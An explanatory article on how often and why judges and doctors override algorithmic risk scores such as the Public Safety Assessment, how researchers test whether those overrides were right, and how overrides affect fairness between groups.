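# When judges and doctors override algorithmic predictions, and whether their overrides make decisions fairer

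## Risk scores in courts and hospitals, and what an override is

Many courts in the United States give judges risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, and hospitals give doctors risk scores for patients. A risk score is a statistical estimate, expressed as a number or category, of how likely a bad outcome is, such as a missed court date or a heart attack. A rule often turns the score into a recommendation, such as releasing a defendant or testing a patient. The judge or doctor still makes the final decision, which is called an override if it differs from the recommendation.

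Overrides are common. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) report in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of bail cases. People are left in charge in the hope that they know things the algorithm does not and can correct its mistakes. But they can also bring back the biases and errors that led courts to adopt an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) focus on this tension in their study of bail judges, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*.

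### A bail case, from arrest to decision

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring tool for decisions about release before trial. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA* also lists more than a hundred counties and cities. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, the PSA's developers started with about 1.5 million past cases and kept the 746,525 in which the defendant was released at some point before trial. They chose nine risk factors from 960 candidates.

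The nine factors are the person's age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. Race and gender are not included. Staff use only administrative records. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) forbids them to use juvenile history or anything the person says in an interview, so a new job or a sick child cannot change the score.

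Suppose police arrest a man of 30 for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one old misdemeanor conviction that brought no jail time, and one missed court date last year. The point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him these totals:

| Fact in the record | Points: missed court | Points: new arrest | Points: new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
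| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Result | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | no violence flag |

His age adds no points. At 22 he would have received two more points for new arrest, raising that score to 5.

The scores are only a prediction, and each locality draws up its own grid to match pairs of scores to levels of supervision. The same facts, entered into the same formula, can therefore lead to different conditions in different places. A 4 and a 4 mean release with court reminders and no check-ins under the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and the Calaveras County Probation Department in California. The same pair means a check-in at least twice a month under Boone County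 Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*. Under the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, it means intensive supervision, and a violence flag would move the man up one more level, to a detention hearing.

They also disagree about whether the result is a recommendation. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* calls the levels "presumptive", a starting point that the judge may depart from when other facts come up. It leaves detention off the grid on the grounds that the law determines who may be detained. New Orleans uses the word "recommendation" and puts the detention hearing on its grid. In Dane County, a formula combines the PSA scores with other information and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release without a deposit. In the large mid-Atlantic city that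 Angelova and colleagues studied, the recommendation is to release or detain.

Override rates are therefore hard to compare between courts. The direction of an override is easier to compare. A harsh override means detaining or setting bail for someone the algorithm recommended releasing, and a lenient override means releasing someone it recommended detaining (or, in Dane County, someone for whom it recommended cash bail). These labels are a little rough, since some defendants pay their bail and are released, just like those on a signature bond.

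### An emergency patient

The same steps occur in a hospital, though they can be harder to see. In an invented case, a woman of 58 comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and a model uses her age, history and blood results to predict a 3% chance of a heart attack. The hospital recommends further tests at or above a cutoff of 2%, so the screen shows "test". The doctor learns that the pain began when she lifted a heavy box and that it sharpens when he presses on her ribs. He decides to send her home, which is an override because it goes against the recommendation.

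Many clinical tools never show the first two steps. An image model may mark a suspected fracture on an X-ray, and a large language model may list possible diagnoses based on the notes. A doctor who sees only the suggestion cannot tell whether the tool suggested a condition because it is likely or because it is unlikely but too dangerous to miss.

Court tools are much simpler. Reviewing the field in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most risk tools now in use rely on older statistical methods. The PSA's points appear to be the rounded output of a logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. The only working machine-learning system the reviewers could identify in criminal risk assessment was at Pennsylvania's parole board. This may be because machine learning helps most with rich data such as images and text, while a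 court has a short list of facts about age and criminal record. A finding about judges using a nine-item point scale may not apply to radiologists using an image model.

### Two kinds of error

Either decision-maker can be wrong in two ways.

| | Would not have had the bad outcome | Would have had the bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as low-risk (released, sent home) | Correct (true negative) | False negative: the defendant is rearrested, or the patient has a heart attack at home |
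| Treated as high-risk (bail or detention, further tests) | False positive: needless bail, or a needless test | Correct (true positive) |

The columns refer to what would have happened if the court had released the defendant or the hospital had sent the patient home. Nobody can observe this outcome for a defendant who is detained, which is known as the selective labels problem. Overrides move people between the rows. A lenient override either corrects a false positive or creates a false negative, and a harsh one either corrects a false negative or creates a false positive.

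How the two errors compare in seriousness determines where the cutoff belongs. Ben-Michael and colleagues attach a cost to each cell and fix the cost of a false negative at 1. Let a false positive cost *c*, let correct decisions cost nothing, and let *p* be the chance of the bad outcome. Releasing the person then has an expected cost of *p*, and setting bail has an expected cost of *c*(1 − *p*). Bail is the cheaper choice when

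*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

Someone who thinks a needless bail order is as bad as a rearrest (*c* = 1) should set bail only when the risk of rearrest is above 50%. Someone who would accept four needless bail orders to prevent one rearrest (*c* = 1/4) should set bail when the risk is above 20%. The hospital's 2% cutoff makes sense if one missed heart attack is as bad as 49 needless tests. No data set contains the right value of *c*, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of cutoff as a normative question.

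### Disagreeing about the risk, or about how much risk to accept

This gives a judge two different grounds for an override. Say a county recommends bail above a 25% risk of rearrest, and the tool puts a defendant at 30%. One judge accepts the 30% but thinks jail does so much damage that she would set bail only above 40%. A second judge accepts the 25% cutoff but puts the risk at 15%, because the defence lawyer tells him that the defendant has found steady work and a place to live. Both judges release the defendant, and the court records both decisions the same way, as lenient overrides.

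What the lawyer said is private information, meaning facts that the human can see and the algorithm does not use, whether or not they help prediction. It may help predict the outcome, or it may only be persuasive.

Angelova and colleagues separate the two grounds using two rates from a judge's whole record: her release rate (the share of defendants she releases before trial) and her misconduct rate (the share of those released who miss court or are rearrested before their case ends). If she differs from the algorithm only in how many people she wants to release, her misconduct rate will match the algorithm's at the same release rate. If she differs about who is risky, her misconduct rate will be lower than the algorithm's if she predicts better and higher if she predicts worse.

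Some overrides don't clearly fit either ground. The PSA gives a very low score to a person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge, and the publisher's guide lets localities advise judges to supervise such people more closely. A judge who does so may believe the score but still consider the possible harm too serious. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges may also aim to deter or punish, although in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allows bail judges to consider only factors relevant to the risk of misconduct.

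### How well the court tools predict

An override would be hard to defend if the scores were nearly always right. They are a good deal weaker than that.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure here. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts "no" for everybody is right more than 95% of the time but is useless. Researchers mostly report the AUC (area under the curve) instead. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who missed court than to a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found values from 0.64 to 0.73.

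Recent local studies of the PSA found AUCs near that range for two of its three predictions. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) examined 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico judicial districts and found an AUC of 0.713 for missed court dates and 0.678 for new arrests. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) found 0.633 and 0.658 in Multnomah County, Oregon. The violence flag's AUC was much lower, at 0.584 in New Mexico and 0.524 in Multnomah County, which is barely better than chance. Multnomah County had already decided not to show judges the flag.

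The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. To know what a given score means in practice, one needs the outcomes at each score. In New Mexico, 90% of released defendants with the lowest missed-court score came to court, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest. A judge who assumed that everyone with the highest score would miss court would have been wrong about nearly half of them. Scores also mean different things in different places. A missed-court score of 4 corresponded to a 63% appearance rate in New Mexico, but the rate for that score in Boone County's grid is 71%.

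### Three measures of fairness

Errors on this scale have to fall on somebody, and there are several ways to ask whether they fall fairly on different groups.

The simplest is equal treatment at the same score: two defendants with a 4 and a 4 should get the same decision whatever their race. A second measure is equal error rates. Among people who would have stayed out of trouble, each group should face the same chance of needless detention, and among those who would not, the same chance of release. The third is equal treatment at the same true risk, and a gap between groups on this measure is an unwarranted disparity. (If "true risk" means simply whether the person would have had the bad outcome, yes or no, the third measure turns into a comparison of error rates.)

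A risk score can differ from a person's true risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that a tool that ignores gender can overpredict reoffending by women. When it does, a judge who treats men and women with the same score alike is harsher on women than on men with the same true risk. Something similar can happen with race, because the tools use criminal records shaped by past policing and prosecution.

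If one group has a higher rate of bad outcomes than another, it will usually also have a higher false positive rate, even when the score matches true risk perfectly. More of its members score above any common cutoff, including more who would not have had the bad outcome. Equalising the error rates would require a separate cutoff for each group, and then some people with the same true risk would get different decisions.

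A small invented example shows the size of the effect. Low scorers have a 10% risk, high scorers have a 40% risk, and the court detains all the high scorers. Group A has 80 low scorers and 20 high scorers. Of its 84 members who would have stayed out of trouble, the court detains 12, or 14%. Group B has 50 of each, and the court detains 30 of the 75 who would have stayed out of trouble, or 40%. The court treats people with the same score the same way in both groups. A judge who overrides the rule to release more of group B's high scorers narrows the gap in false positives by treating people with the same risk differently according to their group.

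## How researchers tell whether an override was right

An override is right if following the algorithm would have turned out worse. Because of the selective labels problem, lenient overrides are easier to check than harsh ones. Court records show what a defendant did after a lenient override, but not what he would have done without a harsh one.

Even for a lenient override, the outcome of a single case is weak evidence of whether the judge was right. If a judge correctly puts defendants' risk at 15% and releases them, about one in seven will still get into trouble. So researchers average over hundreds or thousands of cases, and they have to account for the hidden outcomes in those averages.

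### Outcomes that the decision hides

Lakkaraju and colleagues named the selective labels problem in 2017. (A "label" is the recorded outcome that an algorithm learns to predict.) The problem arises in lending as well as bail. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls encountering it as a graduate student, when he advised a company that made very small loans. If a loan officer had approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, the records showed whether the borrower repaid, but if the officer had refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved, there was no repayment record.

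In a hospital, which outcomes are hidden depends on what researchers want to know. A blocked artery usually shows up only if the doctor orders a test, so researchers usually can't tell which of the patients sent home untested had one. The 58-year-old woman with sore ribs was one of those patients. If she never comes back, her record won't show whether the doctor judged well or she was lucky.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the algorithm's training data have the same gap. The PSA's developers, for instance, could use only data on defendants whom a court had released.

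Researchers can fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. In a study of a Virginia sentencing tool described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, researchers made this assumption and acknowledged its limitation. It assumes away the private information whose value is in question, so it underrates judges who use such information well and overrates judges who react to irrelevant details. Take 100 defendants with the same score, 30 of whom would offend if released. A perceptive judge detains 20 people, 12 of them future offenders. That leaves 18 offenders among the 80 she releases, or 22.5%, and a researcher who applies that rate to the detained will credit her with stopping 4.5 offenders instead of 12. A judge who reacts to irrelevant details might detain 20 people of whom only 2 would offend. The released group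 then has a rate of 35%, and the researcher credits him with stopping 7 offenders instead of 2.

Researchers can also assume nothing about what detained defendants would have done if released, and calculate results for the two extremes, in which all of them would have offended or none would. Angelova and colleagues did this for the 62 judges in their mid-Atlantic city and found that the share who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

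### Other aims, and arrests as a measure of crime

Even if researchers knew the hidden outcomes, a judge's decision that looks like a bad prediction might instead reflect another goal, such as deterrence or punishment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. It is one reason so much of the research concerns bail, where the law often gives judges a narrow task.

Even when the law gives judges a narrow task, they may have other motives. A judge may care more about violence than about missed hearings, or may want to spare young defendants. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and then with each kind of misconduct weighted by its estimated cost to society. They also ran it separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. The results changed little, so different priorities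 are an unlikely explanation for the differences they found between judges. These checks can't rule out every motive, since a judge may respond to something that none of the categories captures.

The outcome may also be badly measured. Rearrest rates depend on policing as well as on crime. Suppose that 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new crime. Police catch half of these offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second, so the recorded rearrest rates are 10% and 5%. An algorithm trained on the records will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. A judge who overrides it and treats the two neighbourhoods alike is right about crime, but her overrides will look like mistakes in the data. This problem is called label bias, and none of the methods described below corrects it, because they all take the recorded outcome as given.

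Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies of missed court dates, which don't depend on how many officers patrol a street. But these studies don't measure new violence, so they can't settle the question for a community that worries mainly about violence.

### Comparing at the same release rate

The comparison that Angelova and colleagues make between a judge and the algorithm, at the judge's own release rate, comes down to one subtraction:

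difference = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm),

where *M* is the misconduct rate. A positive difference means that the judge chose less accurately than the algorithm would have.

In an invented example, an algorithm would release 800 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 112 would offend ("offend" here includes missing a court date). Its misconduct rate is 14.0%. A judge also releases 800 people, but she detains 100 of those the algorithm would release and releases 100 others instead, 20 of whom offend. Whether she has improved on the algorithm depends on how many of the first 100 would have offended.

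| | If 14 would have offended | If 30 would have offended |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders among the algorithm's 800 | 112 | 112 |
| Future offenders she detains instead | −14 | −30 |
| Offenders she releases instead | +20 | +20 |
| Offenders among her 800 | 118 | 102 |
| Her misconduct rate | 14.75% | 12.75% |
| *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm) | +0.75 points | −1.25 points |

She breaks even if 20 of the 100 people she picks would offend. The 14 in the first case is what she would have got by picking 100 of the algorithm's 800 at random, since 14% of that group would offend. To do better than break even, she has to find people who are clearly riskier than their scores suggest.

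In a real court, the researcher can count the offenders among the judge's 800, but can't count the algorithm's 112 offenders because 100 of the people it would have released are in jail. Angelova and colleagues estimate that number using the way judges are assigned. Judges in the city they study work rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. On average, then, every judge faces the same mix of people.

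Researchers first pick a score cutoff and look only at defendants at or below it. If one judge released nearly all of them, her misconduct rate would be close to the rate the algorithm would get by releasing them all. Because every judge gets the same mix of defendants, her rate could be used for the whole court. If no judge is that lenient, the researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, fit a line and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Suppose that, among the 800 people in the example, judges who release 80% see misconduct of 12% and judges who release 90% see 13%. The line reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimate of the algorithm's misconduct rate.

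They then repeat this for many cutoffs and join up the results to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate the judges actually use. Finally, they subtract that estimate from each judge's own rate and calculate what share of judges have higher or lower misconduct rates than the algorithm. They have to correct these shares for chance, because a judge with few cases can look very good or very bad by luck. Most individual estimates are too noisy to grade a named judge.

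The extrapolation builds on *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022), which estimated average misconduct risk separately by race. The paper used these estimates to attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to the disparate impact of release decisions.

The estimate depends partly on the shape of the line. For all defendants in the mid-Atlantic city, a straight line gave a misconduct rate of 14.7% at full release, with a standard error of 1.0 point. A more flexible line, which gives more weight to the most lenient judges, gave 13.5%. This 1.2-point difference is larger than the 0.75 points separating the judge from the algorithm in the first case above. The choice of line matters less when the gaps between judges and the algorithm are large, or when many judges already release nearly everyone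 with a low score, so that the line extends only a short way beyond the data. Both were true in this city.

An advantage of the method is that it does not assume a strict judge detains everyone a lenient judge would detain, plus some more. Many earlier studies of randomly assigned judges made that assumption. It amounts to assuming that all judges rank defendants equally well, which would be an odd starting point for a study of whether some judges predict better than others.

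Because the method holds the release rate fixed, it cannot show whether the judge releases too many people or too few. That depends on the cost *c* of a needless detention.

### The same overrides, split by group

A judge can make more accurate decisions than the algorithm and still treat one group worse. In the second case above, 30 of the 100 newly detained defendants would have offended and 70 were harmless. Of the 100 newly released, 20 offended and 80 were harmless. Suppose the defendants belong to two groups, A and B, with 400 harmless people each, and the algorithm alone would wrongly detain 50 people in group A and 62 in group B.

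| Harmless people detained | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| By the algorithm alone | 50 (12.5%) | 62 (15.5%) |
| Newly detained by the judge | +20 | +50 |
| Newly released by the judge | −40 | −40 |
| After her overrides | 30 (7.5%) | 72 (18.0%) |

Wrongful detentions fall by 20 in group A and rise by 10 in group B. There are fewer wrongful detentions in total and fewer offenders are released, but the gap between the groups grows from 3 points to 10.5. Her lenient overrides released 40 harmless people from each group, and the gap grew because of her harsh overrides. Nobody sees what the people she detained would have done if released, so researchers who checked only the people she released would miss the wider gap.

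### Randomising whether the judge sees the score

Comparing a judge with the algorithm does not show what she would have decided without seeing a score, but an experiment can. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues randomised whether the judge received the PSA material in each case. The judge still made every decision, so this design can be used where the law would not allow an algorithm to decide.

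In this experiment too, the outcome under release stays hidden for people given bail, whether or not the judge sees the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that this selective labels problem makes each false positive rate unknowable, but that the difference between the two rates can still be known. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the judge sees the score in 1,000 cases and not in another 1,000.

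| | With the score | Without the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, not rearrested | 600 | 570 |
| Released, rearrested | 150 | 140 |
| Given bail | 250 | 290 |

The false negatives can be counted directly. There are 150 with the score and 140 without it, a rise of 10. The false positives can't be counted directly because they are mixed in with the other people given bail. But cases were assigned to the two columns at random, so both columns should contain about the same number of harmless people, *H*. Every harmless person was either released, and appears in the first row, or given bail, and is a false positive. The false positives are therefore *H* − 600 with the score and *H* − 570 without it, which is 30 fewer with the score whatever the value of *H*. If *H* is 750, for example, there are 150 false positives with the score and 180 without it.

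In this example, the score prevents 30 needless bail orders but leads to 10 more rearrests. If a needless bail order does *c* times as much harm as a rearrest, the score changes total harm by 10 − 30*c*, so it helps if *c* is above one-third.

D’Amour shows that the same answer can be reached from two figures that many courts already keep. With both expressed as shares of all cases, the change in expected cost is

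(1 + *c*) × (change in released-and-rearrested) − *c* × (change in release rate).

With *c* = 1, the example gives 2 × 1% − 4% = −2%, or 20 fewer errors per 1,000 cases. Lakkaraju and colleagues had already proposed comparing decision-makers on these two figures. The newer result adds a principled way of weighing one against the other.

The argument holds whatever private information the judge uses, but only if the score affects the defendant solely through her decision. The comparison fails if, for example, she tells a man that a computer has rated him dangerous and this changes how he behaves. It also fails if seeing scores in some cases changes how she decides the others. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to limit this risk by using only first arrests. They analyzed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled, and found no significant change in either kind of error.

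A subtler limitation is that the method classifies defendants only by what they would do if released without bail. Some defendants would be rearrested whether or not the judge set bail, for instance because they would pay it and go home. Setting bail would not prevent the rearrest in such a case, but the method still counts it as the correct decision. Accounting for what would happen under both decisions requires stronger assumptions.

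The experiment measures how the score affects the judge's decisions, which isn't quite the same as whether her overrides were right. To get closer to that, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases in which the PSA recommended bail. Releasing a harmless person in that group is a correct lenient override, and they could compare how often this happened with and without the score.

### Bounds on an algorithm acting alone

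Researchers can only estimate a range for the algorithm's error rate in the Dane County experiment, because the algorithm never decided a case alone. They can calculate that range because they know the algorithm's recommendation in every case, including those in which the judge never saw it.

If both kinds of error count equally (*c* = 1), the judge with 1,000 defendants can be compared with the algorithm using only the 200 people on whom they disagree. She released 100 of them against its recommendation, and 20 offended. She made 20 errors in that group, while the algorithm would have made 80 by detaining the people who did not offend. The other 100 are her harsh overrides, and because she detained them, no one knows whether they would have offended. If none of them would have, she made 100 errors in this group and the algorithm would have made none, so the algorithm would be 40 errors better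 overall. If all of them would have, it would be 160 errors worse.

The algorithm alone is therefore between 4 percentage points better and 16 points worse than the judge. D'Amour explains that with a single decision-maker, the width of that range is always (1 + *c*) times the share of cases that the human refused and the algorithm would have accepted. Here it is 2 × 10% = 20 points. Because the range includes zero, we can't tell from this judge's records alone which of the two is better.

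A randomised experiment narrows the range because researchers can observe outcomes both with and without the algorithm's score. Suppose the algorithm would release 80 of every 100 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 68 of those 80, of whom 60 stay out of trouble and 8 are rearrested. With the score, she releases 69, of whom 58 stay out of trouble and 11 are rearrested. Taken alone, the first result leaves 12 outcomes unknown and the second leaves 11. But random assignment means that both results describe the same population, so at least 60 of the 80 would stay out of trouble if released and at least 11 would be rearrested. Only 9 remain uncertain. Researchers can't narrow the range further by adding up everyone released in either group, because they don't know how many defendants the judge would release both with and without the score.

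The bounds are most useful when the algorithm is harsher than the human, because the algorithm would then have accepted few of the people the human refused. In Dane County, the PSA was harsher than the judge, and the bounds were tight enough to show that following the PSA alone would have produced more needless bail orders than the judge did. Researchers can use the same data to test any other rule whose recommendations they can compute afterwards, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did with Llama 3, an openly available large language model.

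### New York: the early benchmark and its reanalysis

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which shaped much of this work, trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013 and examined how it would have done in the judges' place. The study was not an experiment, and the judges had not seen the algorithm.

Kleinberg and colleagues also relied on near-random assignment of defendants to judges. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one 80, with both seeing the same mix of defendants. The researcher uses the algorithm to identify the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and counts them as jailed. All 90 outcomes are known because the lenient judge released everyone in that group, so the researcher can compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. For people whom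 even the most lenient judges detained, Kleinberg and colleagues had to try a range of assumptions.

In the simulation, the algorithm could have cut crime, which here mostly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. It could have done so while reducing racial disparities. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the strict judges jailed additional defendants from all levels of predicted risk, rather than just the next-riskiest people after those whom lenient judges would detain. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and detaining low-risk people accused of something serious.

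These figures compare judges as a group with a single rule. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, reanalysed the same court data and pointed out that such a comparison assumes that all judges weigh the two errors alike, that they weigh them the same way for every kind of defendant, and that they all have equally good private information. If any of these assumptions is false, some of the apparent mistakes may reflect differences in values or knowledge.

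His own test is much more lenient toward judges. It lets a judge use private information and set any cutoff she likes, including different cutoffs for defendants of different races and ages. But within a group that shares a cutoff, everyone she releases should look less risky to her than everyone she detains. If her beliefs are accurate, no set of released defendants should miss court more often, on average, than a set of detained defendants would have. If one does, she has misjudged which defendants were riskier.

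To apply the test, Rambachan trained a model on defendants released by other judges and used it to sort each judge's cases into ten bands of predicted risk. He couldn't observe how many detained defendants would have missed court if released, so he used the most lenient fifth of judges to calculate an upper limit. Suppose these judges release 95 of every 100 people in the lowest band, and 5 of the 95 miss court. Even if all 5 detained people would have missed court, the total is at most 10 in 100. A stricter judge who draws the same mix of people releases 80, of whom 4 miss court. At most 6 of the 20 people she detained would have missed court, or 30%. If 40% of the people she releases from the highest band miss court, she has released people who were riskier than some of those she detained, and no private information can explain that.

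Rambachan applied this test to the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. Between 20% and 32% of them failed, depending on which characteristics he allowed to affect their cutoffs. The figure usually quoted is the lowest, that at least 20% of judges, or five of the 25, make systematic prediction mistakes. That minimum comes from applying a strict correction for running many tests at once, and without the correction about half the judges failed. A judge who passes may still predict poorly, because loose ceilings leave many mistakes undetected.

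The finding still rests on one assumption about judges' motives. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) gives the example of family circumstances, which are missing from the records. If marriage made a defendant more likely to miss court and also made judges more reluctant to jail him, a judge could fail the test without mispredicting anything. Some assumption about motives is unavoidable, because any pattern of decisions could be called rational if there were no limit on what judges may care about. Rambachan and Ludwig also note that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, after these cases were decided.

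The judges who failed consistently behaved as though very safe and very risky defendants were more alike than they were. Their worst misrankings all involved people in the two lowest or two highest bands of risk. Rambachan therefore simulated a rule that replaces these judges' decisions only at the extremes and leaves the rest to them. Under the least favourable outcomes that the data allow, this rule did at least as well as the judges at every value of *c* he tried, and up to 20% better at some. When a needless detention was counted as 0.3 to 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date, replacing these judges entirely brought no improvement or made things worse, possibly because they had useful information about medium-risk defendants that the algorithm lacked.

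## Why judges depart from risk scores

Court records show when a judge departed from a recommendation but rarely why. Researchers who have interviewed and observed judges have found four main reasons. Judges know facts the tool leaves out, they fear blame, they distrust the tool, or they have aims other than preventing the outcome it predicts.

Much of the evidence comes from three interview studies. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (*The Intuitive-Override Model*, 2021) interviewed judges in three cities that adopted the PSA early. Esthappan (*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, 2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and watched 50 hours of bail hearings in one of them. Pruss (*Ghosting the Machine*, 2023) interviewed 15 Pennsylvania judges about a sentencing tool. Judges who agree to an interview may not be typical, and people don't always know why they decided as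 they did, so these studies are better evidence of which reasons exist than of how often each one leads to an override.

### Facts the tool leaves out

The PSA judges told DeMichele and colleagues that they looked for things the tool doesn't count, such as mental illness, a weapon or an injured victim. Several brought up domestic violence cases, where they wanted the police report, the victim's statement and any history of abuse, and would consider an override if the victim was afraid of the defendant.

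Facts missing from a risk score can lead judges to override it in either direction. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. His score was high, and the recommendation was for the strictest conditions or electronic monitoring. She rejected the recommendation because the score came from a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched her handle a felony battery case involving an extended magazine, which lets a gun hold more ammunition than usual. The public defender was citing a low score to argue for release when Garcia interrupted and ordered detention.

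Most of Esthappan's judges thought it acceptable to set the score aside when the charge was serious. One said he followed the tool for people he was going to release without conditions anyway, but used more discretion in other cases. Scepticism about the score's handling of violence has some basis, since the PSA's violence flag did barely better than chance in Multnomah County. But Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges in New York gave the charge too much weight. Extra information helps only judges who know how to interpret it, and some judges use private information much better than others.

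Judges also need time to find these facts. The bail hearings in Esthappan's four courts typically lasted about five minutes, and in three of the counties a shortage of public defenders left many defendants with no one to speak for them. One judge said the score was most useful when he had rushed into court without reading the file. Another relied on it mainly when it was very high or very low, and found middling scores unhelpful. Relying on the extreme scores may be sensible, because the New York judges who failed Rambachan's test made their worst mistakes with the safest and riskiest defendants.

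### Fear of blame

If a judge releases someone who then hurts a person, the case may end up in the news, but nobody finds out when she detains someone who would have done no harm. This lack of information, which researchers call the selective labels problem, also protects judges from criticism for harsh decisions. Judges in one of the four counties Esthappan studied had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid decisions that might put them in the paper the next day. In two of the counties, judges had to stand for re-election.

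This fear should produce more harsh overrides than lenient ones. If a judge releases a high-scoring defendant and things go wrong, her critics can quote the score in the file. Esthappan found no comparable political consequences for detaining a low-scoring defendant. She also cites a statistical analysis by Angelova and colleagues, which found that judges made more harsh overrides after a highly publicised event, such as when another defendant released by a local court was arrested for a violent crime. The facts of individual cases can't easily explain this increase.

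A low score can also make it safer for a judge to be lenient. One judge told Esthappan that he sometimes cited the score to justify releasing a man when the victim wanted him locked up. In the courtroom she observed, judges routinely began by announcing that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When they went against the score, they said they were ruling "despite" it and added a few stock remarks about the case. A judge's remarks in court may therefore reveal little about her actual reasons.

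Virginia provides indirect evidence that risk scores give judges cover, meaning protection from blame, for lenient sentences. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined a tool that the state introduced in 2001 for sentencing sex offenders. A high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score changed nothing. Yet after the tool was adopted, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac favor the explanation that judges could use a low score to defend a lenient sentence if the offender committed another crime, and several judges told them this. Judges might instead have learned that these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, but the score only ranked offenders and gave no probability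 of a new crime. Albright (2025) tested the cover explanation more directly with bail recommendations in Kentucky and also found results consistent with it.

### Distrust and indifference

The evidence is mixed on whether judges override risk scores because they distrust them. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79% said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations. These figures are self-reported, and actual compliance may be lower.

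Even the judges who liked the PSA best didn't feel they needed it. They told DeMichele and colleagues that it was useful for younger and less experienced judges, but that it mostly confirmed what they themselves had already decided. Other judges asked whether factors that predicted missed court dates elsewhere would do so in their own city, and wanted the PSA tested on local data. That is reasonable, because the same PSA score corresponds to different appearance rates in different places.

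Pennsylvania's sentencing tool is an extreme case, because judges there almost never used it. A 2010 law required the state's sentencing commission to build it, and courts adopted it in July 2020. The commission received more than a hundred public comments, most of them hostile and many about racial bias, and responded by removing the most disputed parts. In the final version, judges saw no score. For low-risk and high-risk defendants, the sentencing form included the words "Additional Information", which meant the judge should consider ordering a background report.

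Only two of the 15 judges Pruss interviewed regularly looked at this line, and neither could remember it ever changing a decision. Most found it useless because they already had settled habits about when to order reports, and in many counties the reports held little that they couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. Several didn't know where on the form the line appeared. One didn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Judges also objected that a report could take 60 days or more, so ordering one for a low-risk defendant might keep him in jail longer than his sentence would have.

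Judges also expressed distrust, usually later in the conversation. About half worried that using a formula meant ignoring the humanity of the person in front of them. Some thought the tool was racially biased, and some thought an experienced judge would do better. One said that voters had chosen "a judge, not a robot". But a small majority supported using risk tools somewhere in the system, and even self-described enthusiasts ignored this one. Pruss concludes that the main causes were organisational: the tool was aimed at a decision that judges did not want to change, most of its information had been removed, and it was poorly publicised. Her sample is small, and only 17% of the judges she approached took part. But those judges were probably more interested in risk tools than most, so their indifference is stronger evidence that judges in general ignored the tool.

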